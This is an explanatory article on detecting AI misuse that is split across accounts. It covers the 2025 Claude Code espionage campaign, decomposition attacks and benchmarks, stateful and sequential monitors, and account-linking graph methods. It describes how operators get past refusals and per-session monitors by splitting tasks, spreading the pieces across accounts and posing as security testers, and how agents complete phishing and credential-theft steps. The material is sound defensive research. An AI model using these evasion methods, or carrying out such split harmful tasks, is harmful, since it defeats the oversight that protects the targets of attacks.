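# Detecting AI misuse split across many accounts and harmless-looking queries

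## Split misuse and why single-conversation filters miss it

Companies that sell access to AI models try to prevent harmful use by training the models to refuse dangerous requests and by running monitors, which are separate systems that flag requests, answers or actions that look harmful. Most of these defences deal with one conversation at a time. A person can get past them by breaking a forbidden job into pieces that each look harmless, sending the pieces from different accounts and combining the answers. To catch this, a provider has to judge the activity of many accounts together.

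### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a product in which Claude writes and runs code largely by itself. Anthropic's November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People picked the targets and made a few decisions along the way, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it.

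The operators had built a program that held the overall plan. It split each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning for weak spots or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents that lacked the wider context. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also lied to the model, saying they worked for real security firms and were testing clients' defences.

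The attackers ran a network of many accounts, according to Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what the company's models could do in the wrong hands. In testimony of 17 December 2025, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham said that each account used its own instance of the model for parts of the attacks on different targets. The attackers sent their traffic through a private network that hid where the requests came from.

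It is not entirely clear how Anthropic discovered the operation. Anthropic wrote in its report that the "sustained nature" of the attack eventually triggered detection. Graham added that the company runs several automated detectors, including classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules (patterns that security analysts write to recognise malicious files), and that one of these set off a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, write that Anthropic identified the misuse by stitching together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's own account supports a weaker claim, that one detector raised an alarm and investigators then used Claude to analyse the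 data and work out how far the operation reached. Evidence from across the accounts probably revealed the size of the campaign, but nothing Anthropic has published shows that it raised the first alarm.

The operators were also conspicuous because, at its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace no human team could match. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.) A slower operator would have given investigators less to notice. Outsiders can't check much of the report because it gives neither the number of accounts nor any technical indicators, which Anthropic shared privately with partners.

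### What a provider sees

A provider's record of an account includes the details the customer supplied at sign-up and the network addresses they connect from. Each account contains sessions, or conversations, and within a session the model can draw on everything that came before. A session consists of requests and answers. When the model works as an agent, the session also includes tool calls, in which the model sends an instruction to run a command or open a file and receives the result. A trace is any recorded feature that two accounts can share, such as a payment card, a target address or an identically worded prompt template.

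The standard monitor, as Brown and colleagues describe it, is another language model that reads the current session, including the newest request, and returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the provider blocks the request or examines it more closely. Two measures of the monitor's performance are recall, the share of harmful items it catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

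Even a small false-positive rate can overwhelm a provider with false flags, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. In one of their simulations, Brown and colleagues hid 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless conversations would produce 272 false flags, as many as there were harmful conversations to find, and real traffic is likely to be far more lopsided. A rate that seems tolerable per conversation may also be too high when applied to whole accounts. At 1 percent per conversation, an innocent customer with 100 conversations has about a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

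Such a monitor catches far fewer attacks when the job is split across contexts. Brown and colleagues gave agents difficult hacking exercises and tested whether a monitor could tell these apart from ordinary software work. When the attacker broke the exercise into pieces but sent them all in one conversation, the monitor caught it essentially every time at modest false-positive rates. When a supervising model gave the pieces to agents with separate contexts, the monitor caught the attack about 20 percent of the time. Both attackers split the task, so most of the drop in detection seems to come from spreading the pieces across contexts. The monitor was a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and a stronger one might well do better.

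More training can improve the monitor only so far, because it scores each session without access to the others. If a network administrator and an intruder send the same request with the same history behind it, they get the same score, so a threshold low enough to stop the intruder also stops the administrator. An operator who splits a job across several sessions gets through if each one scores below the threshold, even if a monitor that read them all together would give a score far above it. In the worst case, every piece is indistinguishable from honest work. The monitor did catch 20 percent, which suggests that real pieces can often be told apart from it.

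### Where the idea comes from

A decomposition attack on an AI model breaks a harmful task into sub-requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. Suppose a family has promised not to tell one member where they are taking her on a surprise holiday. She asks her brother whether she needs a passport, her aunt whether to pack a swimsuit and her cousin how long the flight takes. None of them breaks the promise, but she can probably guess the destination from the three answers together.

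Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave an early analysis of such attacks on language models in *LLM Censorship*, calling them "mosaic prompts". They treated a filter as a function that passes a text if it belongs to a permitted set and replaces it otherwise. Such a filter can guarantee that every text it passes is permitted, but it guarantees nothing about what someone builds from several of them. If a forbidden text w can be written as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are permitted fragments and S is the plan for assembling them, the user can collect the fragments in separate conversations and keep S to themselves. They note that Isaac Asimov had described the same loophole in fiction, where several robots, each forbidden to harm people, perform innocent-looking acts that add up to a poisoning.

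Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is limited because the user must already know S and which fragments to ask for. Someone who knows that much may not need the model much. They still concluded that providers should treat this as a computer security problem and manage it with tools such as access controls and user monitoring, because no improvement in the filter would solve it.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, turned the idea into something one can measure. Most safety tests ask whether a model produced a forbidden output, yes or no. They asked instead how much closer the answers bring an adversary to a piece of forbidden knowledge. Let p₀ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer before questioning the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is then

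p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how far the belief moved, and the factor in front gives more weight to an adversary who ends up nearly certain. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold increases, but with natural logarithms the first scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02. That seems right, since the second adversary still knows almost nothing.

Because p₁ depends on all the answers together, no single answer has to reveal much, and a check on single answers can pass every one of them while the total information revealed grows. A provider could try to cap that total, but the facts that help an adversary also help honest users, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that such caps make the model less useful. Their guarantee also covers only an adversary with a limited number of queries, so someone who can open new accounts gets a new allowance of queries with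 each one, unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong together.

A second line of work studies attackers who split a task across different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) observes that in many harmful tasks, the hard parts are harmless and the harmful parts are easy. An attacker can therefore give the hard parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy parts to a weak model with poor safeguards. The combination can far outperform either model alone. At writing deliberately vulnerable code, the pairing with the largest gain succeeded 43 percent of the time, while neither of its models exceeded about 3 percent alone. Gains vary by subject, and *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports smaller ones for cybersecurity questions than for biology.

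Jones and colleagues concluded that a developer who tests each model separately will miss what models can do together. The problem is worse for detection, because the weak model can run on the operator's own computer, where no provider is monitoring it. The provider of the strong model then receives only the harmless part of the job. Even if it linked every account correctly, it might find only reasonable engineering questions and no sign of their purpose.

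### Two kinds of campaign

A campaign is all the activity that serves one operator's goal, across any number of accounts. In a repeated-request campaign, many accounts send the same or similar requests. The main example is distillation without permission, where someone collects a model's outputs in bulk to train another model on them. In a divided-task campaign, different accounts send different pieces of one task. The woman in the family story ran a divided-task campaign. If she had asked ten relatives the passport question, hoping that one would slip up, it would have been a repeated-request campaign.

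The difference determines what evidence a detector can use. Repetition is itself evidence, so a thousand accounts that send the same unusual template stand out even if the template is harmless. When a task is divided, two accounts may never send similar requests, and the link between them is then indirect, perhaps a shared target or the hours at which they are active. A method that finds repeated requests may be useless against a divided task, so a success rate means little unless we know which kind of campaign the testers used.

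Real operations can mix the two patterns. The espionage group divided each intrusion into steps, but it also had about thirty targets and presumably repeated the same steps for many of them. Anthropic has not said what each account was used for, so outsiders cannot tell which pattern was easier to detect.

To compare requests that share few words, engineers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "I forgot my router password" and "locked out of the wifi box at home" lie close together, and a pancake recipe lies far from both. A common measure of closeness multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Embeddings work well for finding repeated requests, because rewording a request changes its list only a little. The pieces of a divided task are harder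 to match, because reading a log file and drafting an email are different activities no matter who asks for them. Brown and colleagues hypothesize that the pieces of a cyberattack keep subtle features of the goal they came from, enough for a stateful monitor (one that remembers earlier requests when it judges a new one) to link them.

Campaign detection also needs its own measure of success. Campaign recall is the share of campaigns in which the monitor catches at least one harmful request, and it can make a weak monitor look effective. If a monitor has an independent 2 percent chance of catching each request in a fifty-request campaign, its campaign recall is about 64 percent, even though it misses 98 percent of the harmful requests. The one request it catches may be the last, so Brown and colleagues also count how many harmful turns the attacker completes before the first flag.

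Social media companies had faced a related problem years earlier with coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a term Facebook popularised in 2018 for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them, often to push a political message. A single post from such an account looks ordinary, so researchers began comparing accounts to find groups whose links, wording or posting times match more often than chance would explain. This method is an attractive starting point for detecting split misuse, where the evidence also lies between accounts, and an AI provider may hold private records, such as payment details, that outside researchers who study public posts never see. But the method relies on accounts resembling each other. Accounts in an influence campaign can hardly avoid this because they have to put the same message in front of many people, and people who copy a model in bulk are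 in a similar position. An operator who divides a task can complete it even if no two accounts look alike.

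## What can be seen in one query or one account

Comparing accounts takes a lot of data and computing, so a provider usually looks for warning signs in single requests first, then in whole conversations, then in the history of one account. Each step reveals more of a task that has been split up, but takes more computing.

### Refusals and guard models

The check that takes the fewest resources is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how well this training works when an operator splits up a task in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit logs or tampering with invoices, which an agent carries out in a test network of databases, file storage and chat. They gave each task to seven agents twice, first whole and then in about six pieces. They wiped the agent's memory between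 pieces to imitate an operator who uses a different account for each one. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from 2026.

Six of the seven agents refused 88 to 96 percent of the whole tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6 percent of the split ones, even though a split task counted as refused if the agent declined a single piece. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 24 percent of the whole tasks. The other six completed at most 2.8 percent of the whole tasks but 43 to 68 percent of the split ones. When a split attack failed, the agent had usually made a mistake.

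A provider can add a guard model, a small model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Kothamasu and colleagues gave three guard models the pieces of their split tasks one at a time, and each model labelled about 97 percent of the pieces benign. Flags on the other 3 percent would still expose some split tasks, but guard models also flag honest work. Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to split into harmless pieces and used the guard models to confirm that this had worked. Their result therefore shows that realistic tasks can be split this cleanly, but it doesn't measure how often real operators manage it.

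Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tried two harmful tasks on nine models. Splitting the tasks across separate sessions raised the average success rate from 18.7 percent in a single request to 37.4 percent, but made no meaningful difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

### Misuse uplift

Success rates overstate the danger if the operator could have done the job without the guarded model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore measure misuse uplift. For a set of harmful tasks T, let r_attack(T) be the share that an operator completes with help from a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and r_weak(T) the share that a weak model without safeguards completes alone. The uplift is

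Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Measuring this requires questions that weak models fail and strong models refuse. If the weak model already knows the answers, it gains nothing from the strong model, and if the strong model answers willingly, there is no safeguard to get around. Strong models rarely refused existing questions. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1 percent of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

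Their own collection, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, started from 4,800 questions that GPT-4.1 had produced by rewriting WMDP questions to be more dangerous. They kept the 4,042 on which three strong models agreed about the answer, using agreement as a proxy for correctness. Of these, they kept the 1,227 that Claude Sonnet refused. Finally, they kept only the questions that two weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs. Fifty biology questions remained, about 1 percent of the original pool. The same process yielded 15 questions on cybersecurity.

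GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, answered 1.3 percent of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When Qwen2.5-7B split each question and combined GPT-5's answers, the success rate was 45.3 percent, and better splitting raised it to 50.6 percent. Four conventional jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into answering the forbidden question itself, reached 18.7 percent at best. Splitting had the clearest advantage over jailbreaks on the models that refused most. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was more willing to answer, jailbreaks worked at least as well as splitting.

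GPT-5's help accounted for roughly 20 to 26 percentage points of the 45 to 51 percent score. The questions have four options, so blind guessing earns about 25 percent, and the weak model alone scored close to that. The gain also depended on the operator's own model. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger model that anyone can download, scored 73 percent both alone and with GPT-5's help. An operator with a good open model may therefore gain nothing from the guarded one on exam-style questions, but may still gain from it on long practical tasks. In DecompBench, a small Llama model with its refusals removed attempted every whole task and completed none. That model dates from 2024 and has only 8 billion parameters, so its failure is weak evidence about stronger open models.

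GPT-5 answered only 48.3 percent of the pieces it received, evidently because many of them did not look harmless enough. Dozens of refusals on related subjects in one account are a much stronger sign of misuse to the provider than the occasional refusal an honest user may get.

### Scoring one query at a time

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a guard model could identify the pieces. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024, and reported its performance as AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve shows how recall and the false-positive rate rise together as the threshold loosens. The AUC is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful query higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful queries score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful query scores higher in five of the six possible pairs,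 so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Llama-Guard-3-8B, scoring one query at a time | Jailbreaks | Decomposed queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training on examples of the attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The training favored the defender because its examples came from the same attack, written by the same model, as the test queries. Even so, the trained guard did only slightly better on decomposed queries than the untrained guard had on jailbreaks. The researchers found a likely reason in a Llama model's internal activations, where jailbreak prompts lay close to refused questions and most decomposed queries lay among questions that models answer freely.

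The test was demanding because the harmless examples were pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, so the guard had to distinguish pieces of a forbidden biology question from pieces of a permitted one. Most of a provider's traffic has nothing to do with pathogens and would be easier to rule out. However, AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones too lax for any provider to use, so a monitor with a good AUC can still be useless at the strict thresholds a provider would need.

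### Reading the whole conversation

A monitor can do better if it evaluates the pieces together. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed sequential monitors, which reread all the user requests and tool results so far each time a new one arrives and estimate the probability that they serve a harmful goal. They tested these monitors on DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful agent tasks split into steps that seem harmless, with people checking the splits. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), Chen and colleagues found that sequential monitors still work well on cheap models, and that mixing unrelated harmless requests in among the steps makes the harm harder to recognise.

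In October 2026 Pramod and colleagues extended the collection's 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences, typically about seven requests long, by having Google's Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and simulate its tools. They then compared monitors that read the full conversation with monitors that read only the agent's newest message. All nine models tested both ways had a higher AUC when they read the full conversation, by 0.03 to 0.09. Even a model with 2 billion parameters kept an AUC above 0.90. When they inserted a harmless request into about half the gaps between harmful ones, recall fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

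The monitor that read single messages reached an AUC of 0.90 on DecomposedHarm, against 0.60 for Llama-Guard on the biology questions. Part of the gap arises because each conversation is scored by its most suspicious message, which gives the monitor many chances to catch it. The pieces also differ, since many sequences in DecomposedHarm include steps that are harmful on their own, such as logging in with stolen passwords, while the biology pieces are factual questions. A detection rate for split misuse therefore depends heavily on how innocent the testers made the pieces, and nobody has published a measurement of how innocent they are in real campaigns.

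AUC also gives a monitor credit for a flag anywhere in a harmful conversation. To check whether the flag comes at a useful moment, Pramod and colleagues marked a harm window in each harmful conversation. The window runs from the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful until the agent carries out the final goal.

In one of their examples, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and starts to send it at message 25. It receives passwords and logs in with them. At message 67 it says it will email the stolen data to the attacker, and at message 68 it does. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor that first flags the conversation at message 1 interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong yet, and one that first flags it at message 71 is too late. Only the first flag counts, so a monitor that flags too early gets no credit even if its later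 flags fall inside the window.

The table gives results for four monitors that run on Gemma 4, at thresholds that flag no more than 10 percent of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's newest message, alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| All the requests so far, taken together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
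| The agent's newest action, in the light of everything before it | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotes that another model has picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the results. When they set the thresholds beforehand using separate conversations, the share inside the window fell to 38 percent for the monitor that scores quotes and to 4 percent for the one that judges the requests together.

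Nearly all the mistimed flags were early, but only one of the 21 that the researchers examined was a plain false alarm. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for someone's credentials, which the researchers deliberately left out of their definition of the window. In the other two, the step was already harmful and the label was late. The monitor that judges requests together often flags the user's request one message before the agent acts on it, just outside the window. When the researchers ignored flags on user messages, its share rose from 17 to 41 percent.

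An early flag is probably a good reason to watch an account but not to close it. The monitors also had trouble telling attempted harm from completed harm. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations but had the agent refuse at the first harmful step. Monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies on most models, and the monitor that judges requests together flagged 95 percent on Gemma 4. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm, but for a provider looking for campaigns, a refused attempt is still evidence about the person who made it.

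These results come from synthetic conversations, and language models chose the message where each window starts. A second model labelled 40 of the conversations and chose the same starting message in about two thirds of them.

A 10 percent false-positive rate is also far too high for a large provider, and at 2 percent most of the main Gemma monitors had no usable threshold. Other designs raise fewer false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Without monitoring, an outside red team had succeeded at least once with 77 of 88 harmful behaviours, and 16 still had a success that the probe missed. But the probe, like the sequential monitors, reads one session at a time, and an operator can open a new session at any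 time.

### Remembering what an account has done

The next step is to combine evidence across sessions. The simplest way is a rolling window, in which the monitor reads as many of the account's most recent queries as fit in its context. This works if a large share of them are harmful. But if an account sends one harmful query in a hundred, a window of 30 will contain none about three quarters of the time, and will seldom contain the two the monitor would need to notice a pattern.

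Brown and colleagues replaced the window with a buffer that keeps the most suspicious queries, however old they are. It works as follows:

1. A guard model, the Llama-Guard they had trained on the attacks, gives each new query a suspicion score.
2. The system compares the score with those of the account's earlier queries and keeps the 30 highest. The test accounts had between 10 and 400 queries each.
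3. A second model reads the saved queries, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful.
4. If it decides that the user is harmful, the system denies the account's later requests.

Harmless queries can now displace a harmful one only if they look more suspicious, so arriving later is no longer enough. With Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model from 2024, as the second model, AUC rose from 0.71 for single queries to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama-Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model was worse at judging single queries but better at judging a collection of them, probably because it could reason about how they fitted together.

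The buffer's usefulness depends on how well the scores separate harmful queries from harmless ones. An AUC of 0.76 means that a harmful query outranks, on average, 76 percent of harmless ones. To stay among the top 30 of 400 queries, it has to outrank more than 92 percent. Some harmful queries will score high enough and others will drop out, and the required percentage rises as the account's history grows. Harmless filler therefore still weakens the signal, though far less than it weakens a rolling window.

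The researchers measured the effect by precision, the share of flags that are correct, at a threshold that catches 90 percent of the harmful cases. When they scored queries one at a time, precision fell from 16 percent when one query in ten was harmful to 0.4 percent when one in 400 was. With the buffer, it fell only from 19 percent to 18 percent, though the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because the buffer judges users and the simpler method judges queries. Even with the buffer, more than four in five flags were wrong, and that share would be higher in real traffic, where harmful users are much rarer.

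In 2026, Isak and Dressman tested a similar buffer and an alternative, Magnet, that keeps no queries. Magnet uses lists, written by experts, of the components an attack requires. For phishing, the list might include a form that captures passwords and code that sends email. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and permanently ticks off any component they contain. The system flags the user once enough of a list is complete. Because Magnet checks what the user has obtained, an innocent-sounding explanation in the prompt makes less difference.

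On 336 test cases, a monitor that judged each session alone caught 45 percent of the attacks. A buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72 percent and Magnet caught 75 percent. The difference between the buffer and Magnet is too small to mean much, but they fail in different ways. Repeated messages can fill a buffer and crowd out other evidence. As copies of one session's messages were added to the history, up to 25, the buffer's recall fell unevenly from 59 to 43 percent. Magnet's recall stayed between 62 and 73 percent, because checking off the same component twice has no effect. However, Magnet can find only attacks whose components somebody has listed in advance, and Isak and Dressman tested it on just two kinds of attack.

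Ordinary filler barely affected either system, in contrast to the 2025 results, probably because the filler was different. Isak and Dressman drew much of theirs from real ChatGPT conversations, most of which look nothing like part of a phishing kit, while the biology benchmark compared dangerous questions with harmless ones on related subjects. An account used for legitimate work in a sensitive field would be harder to judge than either test of Magnet suggests.

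Both systems assume that every query in a campaign comes from one account. If an operator sends six pieces from six accounts, each buffer contains only one piece, so the second model has no collection of queries to analyze. Detection then depends on what the guard model can identify in a single query. Magnet would have six lists with one tick each, none complete enough to flag.

The researchers acknowledge that an operator can get around a record tied to one user ID by spreading requests across accounts. Brown and colleagues point out that opening new accounts takes effort and money, and that switching between them may create anomalies. In 2026, the stateful monitor of Brown and colleagues also pooled suspicious requests from different accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest tying the record to something harder to obtain in large numbers than a user ID, such as a payment card, a device or a network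 address.

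## Linking accounts by the traces they share

Two accounts can have more in common than a payment card. Most researchers who look for coordinated disinformation accounts use records of what each account did to build some version of a coordination network. This is a graph in which each point is an account and a line, or edge, joins two accounts whose traces are unusually similar. An AI provider could build such a graph from its own records.

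### Building the network

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe a general method that starts with a guess about what accounts in a campaign would do alike and unrelated accounts would not. If the campaign promotes a website, for example, the trace might be the links that accounts post. A good trace is one that the operator cannot change without spoiling the campaign. For a study of the 2018 US midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues used the exact sequence of hashtags that an account posted in a day. They reasoned that an operator could reword every post but would keep the hashtags, because they help posts reach their intended audience.

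The analyst next discards accounts with too few traces to compare, then draws a graph with the accounts on one side and the traces on the other. A line connects each account to every trace it has shown. Popular traces are weak evidence, since thousands of strangers may post the same news story, so the analyst gives rare traces more weight. The usual formula, TF-IDF, comes from search engines. The weight of trace t for account a is

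f(a, t) × log(N / nₜ),

where f(a, t) is the number of times the account showed the trace, N is the number of accounts and nₜ is the number of accounts that showed it.

Each account is now a list of weights, and the analyst can measure how similar two lists are. Cosine similarity multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The result is 0 if the accounts share no traces and 1 if their lists are proportional. The simpler Jaccard coefficient ignores the weights and divides the number of traces that both accounts have by the number that at least one of them has.

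The analyst then removes the traces and joins the accounts directly, weighting each edge by the similarity between the two accounts. Network scientists call this projection. Next, the analyst deletes the weak edges and looks for groups among the accounts that are still joined. The analyst can treat every connected set of accounts as a group, or use an algorithm such as Louvain, which searches for sets of accounts with more edges among themselves than expected by chance.

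### An example with a million accounts

Suppose a provider has a million accounts. Two rare traces, r₁ and r₂, each appear on only two accounts, and two common traces, c₁ and c₂, each appear on 100,000. Account A has r₁, r₂ and c₁. Account B has r₁, r₂ and c₂. Account C has only c₁ and c₂.

With natural logarithms, a rare trace has a weight of log(1,000,000 / 2), or about 13.1, and a common one has a weight of log(10), or about 2.3. A and B share both rare traces, so the numerator of their cosine similarity is 2 × 13.1², or about 344. The common trace adds only about 5 to each list's squared length, which comes to about 350. The similarity of A and B is therefore 344 / 350, or about 0.985. A and C share only c₁, so their similarity is about 0.09.

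The unweighted Jaccard coefficient is 0.5 for A and B, which share two of four traces, and 0.25 for A and C, which share one of four. It ranks the pairs in the same order, but it scores one trace shared by 100,000 accounts half as high as two traces that only A and B share.

TF-IDF only partly solves the problem. If a fourth account, D, also has only c₁ and c₂, its list is identical to C's, so their cosine similarity is 1, higher than for A and B. If the two common traces are independent, about 10,000 accounts have both, and any of these with no other traces will match one another perfectly. TF-IDF gives common traces less weight than rare ones, but when every trace in a list is common, dividing by the length cancels out that reduction. Analysts therefore discard accounts with few traces, and a provider would also be wise to require that linked accounts share at least one rare trace.

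Another solution is to leave out the division. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) start from a measure that the physicist Mark Newman devised for scientists who write papers together. Each trace that two accounts share adds 1 / (n − 1) to the strength of their link, where n is the number of accounts that have the trace, so a trace shared by only two accounts counts for much more than one shared by a hundred. Iannucci and colleagues also reduce the weight as the time between the two accounts' actions grows.

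| Pair | What they share | Jaccard | Cosine with TF-IDF | Newman's sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Two rare traces | 0.5 | 0.985 | 2 |
| A and C | One common trace | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00001 |
| C and D | Two common traces and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 0.00002 |

### Deciding which edges to keep

A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one in practice. Building the graph from traces reduces the number, because only accounts that share a trace need comparing. But a trace shared by 100,000 accounts still produces about 5 billion possible edges, nearly all worthless, so it makes sense to drop the most common traces before projection. The amount of computation required has limited research too. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed 125 papers and found that some had analysed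 as little as 1 percent of their data.

Because there are so many pairs of accounts, even a tiny error rate per pair can also make the resulting groups useless. If the method wrongly joins one innocent pair in a million, the network gains 500,000 false edges, an average of one per account. In a random graph, small groups begin to merge into a giant one at about this density. At two false edges per account, about 80 percent of the provider's customers would belong to a single connected group. These figures assume that errors are random, whereas real errors would probably cluster around large companies, universities and popular apps.

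Researchers have mostly chosen thresholds by judgement. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5 or 1 percent of edges in three of their five studies. Such a rule always returns some edges, even if no accounts are working together. Mannocci and colleagues found that thresholds are typically arbitrary, and that one chosen for a particular dataset or trace cannot simply be reused for another.

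A better threshold would come from a null model, a description of how similar accounts would be if they acted independently. Pacheco and colleagues suggested building one by shuffling the lines between accounts and traces many times, but left this for future work. The analyst could then check how often the shuffled data produced a similarity as high as the observed one. Some later studies choose which edges to keep on statistical grounds instead of by strength, but Mannocci and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks well-defined null models.

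### How well it works on social media

In their simplest study, Pacheco and colleagues looked for Twitter accounts that had used the same username at different times, and found 7,879. Unrelated accounts rarely share a username, so the researchers kept every link between accounts that did. One group of six accounts had shared seven usernames, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seemed to be raising money from both sides. In a study of images about the Hong Kong protests, the method picked out 315 of 2,945 accounts, in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

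The hashtag study suggests that AI providers could mistake an app's users for a group coordinating misuse. On the day that Pacheco and colleagues illustrate, the largest group had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president whenever somebody died from gun violence. The app coordinated the accounts, but its users had presumably chosen to join. An app built on an AI model could produce the same pattern, because it may send one prompt template from thousands of customers' accounts.

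Pacheco and colleagues checked their results in three of the studies by labelling accounts by hand and calculating precision, the share of accounts in suspicious clusters that were really coordinated. They could not calculate recall because nobody knew how many coordinated accounts the data contained. Precision also depended on what they counted as a success. It was low in a study of cryptocurrency promotion because many of the clusters were coordinated but were promoting something else.

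Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, later applied the method to video, using 793,000 videos about the US election that 238,000 users posted in August and September 2024. They kept only the accounts with the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure that gives an account a high score if it is joined to many accounts that themselves have high scores. In the August data, they found 68 accounts through shared hashtag sequences, each joined to all the others at full strength. They also found 16 accounts in August and 33 in September through links to the same websites. Many of these accounts appeared in both months, and all of them promoted a film associated with one candidate.

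Here too the researchers judged the clusters by inspecting them, but they also found evidence they had not used to build the network. The usernames of the 68 accounts all began with the same candidate's name, their videos carried the same watermark, and they posted within five minutes of one another. These similarities are unlikely to be due to chance, though they do not establish who ran the accounts. The researchers chose strict thresholds to avoid accusing innocent users, and they describe the result as a lower bound on coordination.

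Several shared traces failed to reveal coordination on TikTok. Linking users whose videos contained similar speech produced a network that stayed dense however strictly it was pruned, because so many people reuse clips from rallies and news programmes. Similar comments mostly came from people reacting to the same video. Accounts that replied to the same users were committed partisans who showed no sign of a common plan. An AI provider should expect similar innocent overlap among students working on one assignment or programmers pasting in the same open-source code.

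### Testing against Twitter's labels

A stronger test needs accounts already identified as coordinated. Twitter published data on accounts it had removed for taking part in state-backed influence operations. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used the accounts from six sets of countries, along with ordinary users who had discussed the same subjects, for a full dataset of 49 million tweets. They built five networks, based on shared retweets, shared links, hashtag sequences, similar text and rapid retweeting.

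With thresholds from earlier research, the five networks had average AUCs between 0.47 and 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tuning the thresholds on the labels raised the averages only to between 0.52 and 0.72. When both methods were tuned for precision, selecting accounts by centrality instead of by the strength of single edges raised precision by 0.42 on average, without much loss of recall. Centrality probably helps because an account in a large campaign may resemble hundreds of others slightly without closely matching any of them.

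No single trace worked for every operation. Shared links connected 94 percent of the Russian accounts but only 44 percent of the Cuban ones, while shared retweets connected 94 percent of the Cuban accounts and 59 percent of the Russian ones. A combined network, which linked any two accounts that had an edge in at least one of the five networks, included 84 to 97 percent of the accounts in each operation. Ranking accounts by their centrality in this combined network gave an average AUC of 0.83.

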